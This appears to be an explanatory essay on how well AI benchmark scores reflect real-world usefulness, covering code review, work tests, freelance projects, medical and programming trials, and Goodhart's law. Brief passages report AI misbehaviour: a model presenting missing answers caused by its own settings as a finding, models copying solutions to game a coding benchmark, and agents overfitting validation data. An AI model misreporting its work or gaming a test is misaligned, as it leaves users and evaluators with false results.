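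Small error rates can also add up over a long job. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. With a 95% success rate per step, the chance that all 20 steps of a job succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Raising that chance to 90% would require a success rate of about 99.5% per step.

A system that succeeds at 95% of steps would finish about 36% of 20-step jobs if its failures were independent, but that is a strong assumption. If 5% of jobs failed at every step and the rest at none, the system would finish 95% of them. An agent that notices its mistakes can also recover from them. With one retry after every failure, the success rate per step rises to 99.75% and the chance of finishing all 20 steps rises to 95%. Noticing errors can therefore matter more than a few points of accuracy, but a benchmark made up of single steps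 doesn't measure it.

### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of project maintainers, who review proposed changes and decide whether to merge them into the code. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models released in 2024 and 2025, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. All but 31 had passed the hidden tests.

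METR did not tell the maintainers where a change came from, and it included 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub as they usually would, except that the projects' automatic checks were not available and METR asked them not to mind if a change came without its own tests. That request favoured the models, since nobody had asked them to write tests.

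The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human changes. METR treated this as the acceptance rate for good work with these reviewers and divided each model's rate by it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get 50%. It counted any change that failed the hidden tests as rejected. This assumption probably introduced little error, since the maintainers found a valid fix among the failed changes on only one of the 27 tasks they checked. The models' adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7. The unadjusted gap was 34.9 points.

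These two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%. The maintainers therefore accepted about 40% of the changes that passed, compared with 68% of the human ones. The 68% used in the adjustment comes from only 47 reviews, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's standard error doesn't include. The adjusted gap would still be substantial at either end of that range, at about 16 points if the true figure were 55% and about 30 if it were 81%.

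The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes had passed every test but didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which matters because somebody will have to read and modify the code later. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where the older model had failed the tests, Opus 4's changes fell short only on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

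Test scores also rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers, but the evidence for this is weak. The standard error was 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and on the scikit-learn tasks the trend was reversed.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises, and better prompts might solve many of the style problems. METR objects to reading a score of 60% to mean that the model can resolve 60% of real issues, but doesn't reject the benchmark as a way of comparing models. The study covered one benchmark and one harness, and the gap may be smaller for newer models.

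### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Evaluators can also find out what a score omits by giving models an organisation's actual work and grading them like employees. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. The models made one attempt at each task, without human help.

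Epoch AI graded the models' work against a rubric of the requirements it would apply to a person's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. They count this as failure because Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back if an employee had submitted it. Somebody would still have to find and correct each mistake.

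A score of 65% also doesn't mean that 65% of the labour is done, because the models may have met the easier requirements. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into useful experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. An error like this can spoil an otherwise competent report, but it would barely lower the score under a rubric that weights every item equally.

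Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style, but it did much better with basic charts. Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The 65% therefore leaves out some work that Epoch AI has already partly automated. As models improve, a test that drops its solved tasks will show less progress than staff see in daily work.

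Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Fable 5.2. In October, GPT-6 Astra had been ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, but the two were level on the work tasks.

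With so few tasks and a single attempt at each, one bad result can move a model's average by several points, so the 17-point gap is a rough figure. The gap may also be specific to the kind of work Epoch AI does, since which model is better at real work depends on whose work the testers chose. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but reports that it was poor at software engineering.

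### The Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3%

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work. It contains 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, including animations, product designs, floor plans and audio. Each project took the professional 28.9 hours on average. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

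Mazeika and colleagues first tried a separate rubric for each project, but found that work could satisfy the items and still fall below professional standards. The 94.4% agreement they report between evaluators is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the AI work was bad. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of it would also agree 94% of the time.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six of the projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 of the set's $143,991, or 1.2% by value. Across all agents, the evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the work and missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

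The best rate was still only 4.2% in February 2026. By July, Claude Fable 5 had raised it to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Better models are only part of the explanation. The first agents had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it found the result acceptable or the budget ran out. The 2.5% figure probably understated what even the 2025 models could do.

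The automation rate can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose each project has 20 requirements, the client insists on all of them, and an agent meets each one independently with the same probability. An agent that meets 83% of requirements would complete 2.4% of projects, one that meets 91% would complete 15%, and one that meets 96% would complete 44%. Real requirements aren't independent, but a modest improvement in the work could plausibly account for much of the rise. When Mazeika and colleagues had evaluators compare the agents' work directly, they found newer models were generally better, even though almost every project still failed.

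A rising automation rate doesn't show that the work has become cheaper. The Center for AI Safety capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 per project. If all 240 projects had reached that cap, each of the 38 or so accepted ones would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $600 for a professional. Actual spending was lower, since most projects finished within the limit. But a client would also have to pay somebody to sort the good work from the bad.

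### Why GDPval scores were so much higher

OpenAI's GDPval also asks experts to compare AI work with a professional's, but the results were very different. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% of its GDPval comparisons at a time when the best agent completed 4% of the Remote Labor Index. Somebody who saw only one of these figures might have concluded that AI could already do most office work, or almost none of it, depending on which one they saw.

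GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts wrote the tasks for the benchmark, and a professional takes about seven hours on average to complete one. Most involve research and writing, and the result is usually a document or spreadsheet. The Remote Labor Index consists mainly of visual and audio work, which models are worse at.

Project length seems to matter less. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates did not fall for projects that took professionals longer. Tasks in APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, take experts only about two hours each, yet the best model scored 30% in February 2026. But its makers deliberately made the tasks harder for models, so its scores aren't directly comparable with GDPval's.

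Judges also answer different questions on the two benchmarks. On GDPval, experts say which of two pieces of work they prefer, or call a tie. An expert can prefer one report to another without being willing to send either to a client. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how OpenAI got the experts to judge as a paying customer would, rather than by superficial features.

### Isolated tasks and whole jobs

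Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores on these benchmarks would not show that AI can take over a job. In each one, the model receives a single set of instructions, works alone and hands in a result. A person doing the same job would often have to find out what the client wants, ask for missing information and revise the work after comments. They would also need to know the company's policies and plans. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index provide only the information the task requires, while in an office the relevant file may be one of hundreds. APEX-Agents does include irrelevant files, but its tasks are still separate from any wider business.

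They expect models that score higher on these benchmarks to also be more useful in practice, mostly for delegating work. Professionals would do less of it by hand and spend more time planning it and checking the results, as programmers already do with coding agents.

The argument is strongest for jobs that depend on long relationships with colleagues and clients, and weaker for freelance work, where a brief and a folder of files may be all that anyone gets. But the Remote Labor Index covers only some freelance work, from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser. An agent that completed every project in the index might still do worse than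 people at the excluded work.

### Whether better metrics close the gap

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that most of these are faults of particular metrics, and that developers can fix them. Developers could run each task several times, publish the cost, count serious errors separately and ask professionals whether they would accept the work. The defenders are right about much of the gap. METR's maintainers caught problems that the hidden tests had missed, and Epoch AI used its own standard of acceptable work to decide that a model could take over basic charts.

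Human judgement is slow, though. On the Remote Labor Index, evaluating each project three times, at 11.4 minutes per evaluation, takes about 137 hours for one model. The Center for AI Safety therefore built an automated judge, an agent that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. It set the judge's threshold so that the judge accepted about the same share of four earlier agents' work as people had (3.3%). The judge then accepted 17.9% of the projects by GPT-5.5, which was not used to set the threshold, while people accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8% and people accepted 8.3%.

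Judging a project requires many of the same skills as doing it. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that didn't match it. To discover this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and agents are still bad at operating such software. The automated judge did rank the models in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.90), which makes it useful for following progress, but not for deciding whether a model's work is good enough to buy. In its November tests, Epoch AI also found that models used as judges preferred their own output to better human work.

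How much an error matters varies from one user to another, so no single published score can weight errors correctly for everybody. A developer could instead report how often each kind of error occurs and let buyers apply their own weights, but this works only if the test cases resemble the buyers' own.

Maintainability is even harder to measure. The maintainers in METR's study judged the code by reading it, and they rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had previously accepted. Their opinion is therefore also an imperfect proxy for the trouble a change causes later.

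## How results change when people use the system

In nearly all the tests described so far, a model receives a finished description of a task and works on it alone. Most people instead type a question into a chatbot in their own words, read the reply and decide what to do about it. Ecological validity is the degree to which the conditions of a test resemble the conditions of use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) follows the psychologist Mark Schmuckler in dividing it into the content a system receives, the task it performs and the context in which it does so. An exam question about a headache can differ from a worried person's message in all three respects. The exam question includes every relevant symptom, asks for a diagnosis when the person wants to know whether to go to hospital, and reaches the model directly instead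 of through a chat product.

When a benchmark resembles real use, there is reason to expect its scores to carry over, but someone still has to check. The simplest check is to keep the questions the same and change only the context.

### The same questions in a chatbot

Testers usually run benchmarks through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests straight to a model. A chat product adds hidden instructions and sometimes filters, tools and memory. Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues sent the same questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through both the API and the chat product. Each version answered every question five times by each route.

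On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower in the chat products. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The largest difference on a single benchmark was in sycophancy, the tendency to flatter the user. That test presents a personal dispute in two versions, with the rights and wrongs reversed, and counts how often the model takes the writer's side both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28.4 points more often in chat.

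Rankings carried over only partly from the API to chat, with an average rank correlation of 0.52. The correlation was 0.11 on the knowledge test MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%. Correlations tend to be weaker when scores are close together, an effect called range restriction, which could explain this difference, though each of these correlations is rough because there were only seven systems. On the bias test BBQ, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 1.3 points higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API but 3.1 points lower in chat.

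Nobody outside the companies knows what causes the gap. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the hidden instructions to their API requests. This made the answers about as inconsistent as those in chat, but it left the accuracy gap almost unchanged. The available settings didn't explain the gap either. A company may also run a slightly different model in its chat product, which outsiders can't verify. Because the researchers turned off memory and turned off or discouraged web search, their figures don't describe the products as many people use them. With search on, a chatbot might well do better on factual questions.

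### A system alone and a person with the system

The unaided scores of a model and a person don't determine how well the person will do with the model. Suppose each gets 60% of cases right and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases, and at least one is right on 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%. Together they score 84% if the person always picks the right answer when only one of them has it, and 36% if the person always picks the wrong one. A combined score doesn't determine how good the model is either, since 60% could come from a good model that people use badly or a weak one whose mistakes they catch.

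Even this wide range holds only if the model receives the same case whether or not a person is involved. If the person has to describe the case and leaves something out, the result can be worse.

To learn whether a system helps people, a tester also needs to know how they do without it. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that evaluations should measure how a system changes what people can do, instead of the quality of its output. It distinguishes immediate help from lasting change, because a student may write better code with an assistant but be no better at programming once it is gone. Its evidence is 28 documented cases from fields such as education, healthcare and software. These cases can show that some systems score well but are of little use, but not how often this happens.

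### Chatbots and medical decisions

Bean, Rocher and colleagues at the University of Oxford compared all three quantities in a randomised trial (*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026). Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmark papers described earlier. The team recruited 1,298 people to match the make-up of the UK adult population and gave them medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name the likely condition and choose what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to an emergency department. Some used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used any other method they liked, and most chose a search engine.

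According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of cases when researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people who used search tools did better, at just over 40%, and that the difference was statistically significant. The models alone chose the right next step about 56% of the time, while people using them did so about 44% of the time, no better than the control group. Because the models were much weaker at advising than at diagnosing, a diagnosis score would have been a poor guide to their advice even when they were tested alone.

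In these conversations, people often didn't know which details mattered and gave them out a few at a time. The models mixed good and bad suggestions, which participants had trouble telling apart, and some participants ignored a correct diagnosis. Small differences in wording also led to very different advice. Two participants described the same kind of stroke to GPT-4o, both mentioning a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised getting help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room, advice that could have killed a real patient.

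Standard medical tests did not predict this, because the question writer has already done the work that the participants found hard. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* points out that doctors normally do this work by asking questions. In a 1975 study, doctors' diagnoses based only on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

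Tests without people can also make a model look worse than it is. An earlier evaluation found that ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that a more natural style of interaction raised accuracy by 6.4 points, and that forcing a model to pick one of four lettered options caused some of the failures. An exam format can therefore overstate or understate a model's quality, so a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points.

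A model's diagnostic ability does sometimes carry over to the people using it. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students. Those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students probably know better than the public what to tell a model and how to judge its reply, but the two trials also used different cases, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of medical training.

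The models in the Oxford trial were among the best of late 2024, and participants acted out a scenario instead of describing their own symptoms. Newer chatbots may be better at asking for missing details. But higher scores on medical exams would be little evidence of that, since the trial's models already identified 95% of the conditions when given the full description.

### Simulated users

Developers can look for such failures without recruiting a thousand people by using simulated users, like the customers in τ-Bench. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from that benchmark. The simulators gave more information at the start than people did and objected less when a conversation went wrong. As judges, they often gave more favourable ratings. The Oxford participants did badly partly because they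 left out information, so a simulated patient that behaves like these simulated customers would tend to hide the problem.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports similar differences in style. Simulated users said things like "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, versus 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. Telling the simulators to be less polite made the results more realistic for the groups they had represented worst. Developers can tune a simulator this way only after collecting conversations with real people to compare it with.

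### Experienced programmers and what they believed

In the medical trial, people failed to access the models' knowledge. Skilled users working on familiar material should have less trouble. METR, which also ran the review of AI code by maintainers, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). The study recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on large, mature projects. Each developer listed real tasks from their project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

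Fixing the tasks before the coin flip removed a weakness of earlier studies, which had counted lines of code or numbers of changes. AI can raise those counts by making code wordier or splitting the work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues instead measured the relative change in time,

S = (mean time with AI allowed / mean time without AI) − 1.

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer with AI, after a correction for how hard they had expected each task to be. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. The developers had forecast 76 minutes, and after the study they still believed it had taken about 80. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast 61 and 62 minutes. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been slight, but savings as large as people expected are hard to reconcile with the data.

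Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where they needed less help. Other trials had found that AI saved 21% and 56% of the time on artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server. Both kinds of result can be right, because a small program written from scratch needs none of the unwritten knowledge that builds up in a project of a million lines.

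The developers estimated the length of individual tasks reasonably well, and their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is harder to observe because a developer can't do the same task for the first time both with and without AI.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Across more than 800 tasks, AI cut the time taken by 18% for the original group (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because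 they didn't want to do them without AI.

If developers hold back tasks from a trial, the estimate of how much time AI saves can shrink considerably. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If developers withhold half of the tasks that AI would speed up, those tasks make up only a third of the trial, and the measured saving is about 17%.

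Asking people directly avoids this problem, but the first trial showed that people's beliefs about their speed can differ from what is measured. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, possibly because they knew about the first trial's findings.

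A third design gives everybody AI and varies the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight. Participants had less reason to drop out because nobody had to give up AI, but the pilot covered only one task and didn't measure how fast people would have been without AI. The 19% slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and experts working on their own code, and METR thinks developers are now likely to be faster with AI than they were then.

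### A trial of AI in breast screening

A Swedish trial measured how AI affected both radiologists' decisions and what happened to patients afterwards. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 105,934 women randomised between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. In the other group, software called Transpara sorted the scans by risk to determine whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and helped them spot suspicious areas.

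Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. This share is called sensitivity, and the total number of cancers includes interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detection didn't come with more false alarms. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, had also found a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups.

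Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, so finding more of them isn't necessarily a benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without, in groups of about 53,000 women each. The 12% reduction could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Gommers and colleagues had set out to show only that AI did not increase the rate by more than 20%. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so they could rule out an increase that large but could not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

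A test of the software alone could have given a much more favourable impression. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Transpara on 117,709 old scans from Norway. Version 1.7, the one in the Swedish trial, gave its highest risk score to 45% of the scans that preceded an interval cancer, but also to 10.1% of all scans. The Swedish programme called back only about 2% of women, so radiologists have to dismiss most of the scans that the software marks as high-risk, and they will dismiss some cancers with them. The 45% figure therefore overstates the share of these cancers that AI could prevent. The number of cancers dismissed depends on the radiologists as well as the software, so researchers have to observe them working together and compare the results with a control group that shows what would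 have happened anyway.

Evidence like this takes years and many participants to gather. The trial took almost five years from the first participant to publication, and 105,934 women were too few to settle whether interval cancers fell. Researchers would need more than a million women for an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%. Interval cancers are also a proxy for deaths from breast cancer, which this analysis did not measure.

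### When the model changes before the trial ends

Critics of such trials object that the results describe a product nobody uses any more. Transpara 2.1 became available in December 2024, more than a year before Gommers and colleagues published. The trial's result can't be assumed to be a lower limit on the newer version's benefit, because version 2.1 was not better in every respect on the Norwegian scans. It gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with an earlier version. For interval cancers the share was practically unchanged at 44.5%, as 23 scans rose to the highest score and 24 dropped out of it. Version 2.1 also gave that score to more of the scans that had led to false alarms (31.4%, up from 25.2%).

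Larsen and colleagues' method suggests a partial answer to the objection. A hospital can test each update on stored scans much faster than it could run a trial, and call for a new trial only if the pattern of scores changes in a way that could affect radiologists' decisions. Because the scans are stored ones, this test detects changes in the software but not in the scans that come in later. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system did well on past mammograms, but that live use at 12 sites revealed a shift in the data that required a new threshold.

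The objection is stronger for chatbots, which companies replace every few months and which can change in many more ways than a risk score. How much it matters depends on how long the outcome takes to appear. Interval cancers take up to two years to appear, whereas the Oxford participants made their decisions in one sitting and METR's pilot took each person eight hours. Researchers could repeat such short trials for each major model, which would be expensive for a benchmark but cheap for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

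## What happens when a score becomes a target

A developer can raise a benchmark score by building a better model, but also in ways that do little for the model's users. Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, warned that a regularity in the data would "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits Marilyn Strathern with the better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The same paper describes a programme in colonial Hanoi that paid a bounty for every rat's tail, which led rat catchers to cut off the tails and release the rats to breed.

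### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. In the simplest, called regressional, selecting by score selects for luck as well as quality. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, and each version's score is its quality plus random noise with the same standard deviation. The scores then have a standard deviation √2 times that of quality. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score will be about 1.87 × √2 = 2.64 standard deviations of quality above average. Half of that is noise, so the winner's expected quality is only 1.32 standard deviations above average.

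Choosing by score was still sensible, since a version picked at random would have an expected quality of 0. But a developer who announces the score of 2.64 overstates the model's advantage by a factor of two. Testing the winner again on new items would correct this, because the new score would average 1.32.

With noise of this kind, selecting harder keeps producing better models, but their scores become more exaggerated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. If such errors are common enough, more selection can be useless or even harmful. Suppose one version in a thousand has memorised the test and gets a perfect score, but is otherwise average. The chance of including at least one such version is 2% among 20 versions and 95% among 3,000, so the winner of the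 larger search will usually be an average model, worse than the likely winner of the smaller one.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the score into a range where it no longer has its usual relationship with quality. On a coding benchmark, a rise from 30% to 50% probably means a model fixes more bugs. Near the maximum, many of the remaining tasks may have faulty tests, and a further rise may come from guessing what those tests require. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolating beyond the data, and describes it as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the relationship can change suddenly.

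Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a score without improving the quality it used to indicate. Scores on a multiple-choice law test may correlate with legal skill because better models are stronger in both. But teaching a model to eliminate implausible options raises its score without making it better at law.

In the adversarial case, whoever takes the test has different aims from whoever relies on the result. A company may want a flattering score to sell its model, while the buyer wants to know how good the model is. AI agents can also get high scores in ways the testers never intended. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

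The categories overlap. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* finds "adversarial" too broad to be much use and doubts that Goodhart's original law was about regressional effects. The regressional kind is still worth separating for benchmarks, because it happens even when everybody is honest and because a second test corrects it. By contrast, a second multiple-choice test would not reveal that a model had only learned to eliminate options.

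### Repeated use of one test set

When people say that a developer has "overfitted" or "gamed" a benchmark, they could mean that the developer used the same test set many times, trained on the test items, trained for the test's format, or published only the best results. Each of these needs a different check.

A test set gives a fair estimate only if the model doesn't depend on it. If a developer keeps changes because they raise the test score, the model comes to depend on the test set, even if no test item enters the training data. After many rounds of this, some of the gains may be due to chance in which items the test contains.

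*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed how bad this could get in machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle. Contestants submit answers to a whole test set. Kaggle shows them their score on a public part of it during the contest, then ranks them on the private remainder at the end. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and 4,000 of them are public. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject could submit random guesses, keep the submissions that scored above 50%, and combine those by majority vote. With a thousand random submissions, the combined answers would score about 61% on the public part but still about 50% on the private part.

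In this worst case, the error in the public score grows roughly with √(k/n) for k submissions and n items. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that such attacks are much less effective when each question has many possible answers.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a contestant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise keeps showing the old one. Contestants therefore can't exploit small chance differences between scores, and the worst-case error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of the square root. But when Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real photo-rating contest, the rankings hardly changed, because the contestants had barely overfitted.

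That contest was typical. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Public scores were generally a good guide to private ones, and even among the top submissions the difference was usually less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had problems with their data. One had a public test set of only 90 items, and another had about 4,000 recordings from just seven people.

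A likely explanation is that successful recipes are simple. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, using AI research agents on eight datasets. One agent tried to improve a model and could check its score without limit on the same validation set (data that developers use to choose between versions). A second agent compressed the winning recipe into a short prompt. A third built a model from that prompt and the training data, without seeing the validation set or the original code. Models built from prompts of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) largely reproduced the original performance.

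A message that short has little room for the accidents of thousands of test items. If only N different messages are possible, then with probability 1 − δ the score on n items differs from the true success rate by at most

√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

for every model that could result from one of those messages. Bertran and colleagues also ran a version of the Ladder that told the agent only whether each attempt had beaten its best so far. With 5,000 items and up to 50 attempts, this guarantees the first score to within about 2.4 points and the seventh improvement to within about 4.7, with 95% confidence overall.

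The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of the 102 cases where an agent set a new best score, its validation result was more than 10% better than its result on data it had never used. These gains disappeared when another agent tried to reproduce them from a short prompt, so failure to reproduce is a useful warning sign of overfitting. The reassuring Kaggle results may therefore not hold when a developer lets an agent pursue a score without restrictions.

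Reusing a test set can also make comparisons unfair even when it raises scores only slightly. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) studied hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as how quickly a model adjusts to each example. They trained 36,000 models, covering eight model designs on each of five datasets. Choosing the settings by test score, instead of by score on separate validation data, raised the average result by 0.08 to 2.81 percentage points. When every design was tuned on the test set, the rankings stayed the same except for one pair of near-equal designs on each of two datasets, but when only one design was tuned this way, it overtook a rival in 18 of 40 cases.

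They used small models and tried 30 random settings at a time, so a search that learned from its earlier results might overfit more. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), which analysed tuning on validation data, found no sign of overfitting in about 60% of runs. That is better than the theory suggests, but tuning did some harm in the other 40% or so.

### Contamination

This evidence gives no reassurance about a model that has trained on the test items. The Kaggle contestants didn't have the answers, but language model developers collect text from much of the public web, which may include both the questions and the answers. The model can then do well by recalling an answer it could not have worked out, and this can happen without anybody intending it.

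One way to detect contamination is to write new questions that match the old ones and compare scores. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote GSM1k, about 1,200 school maths problems that resemble those in the benchmark GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the best models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign that they had seen it before, tended to show larger drops. The comparison is valid only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones, which is easier to ensure for school arithmetic than for research mathematics.

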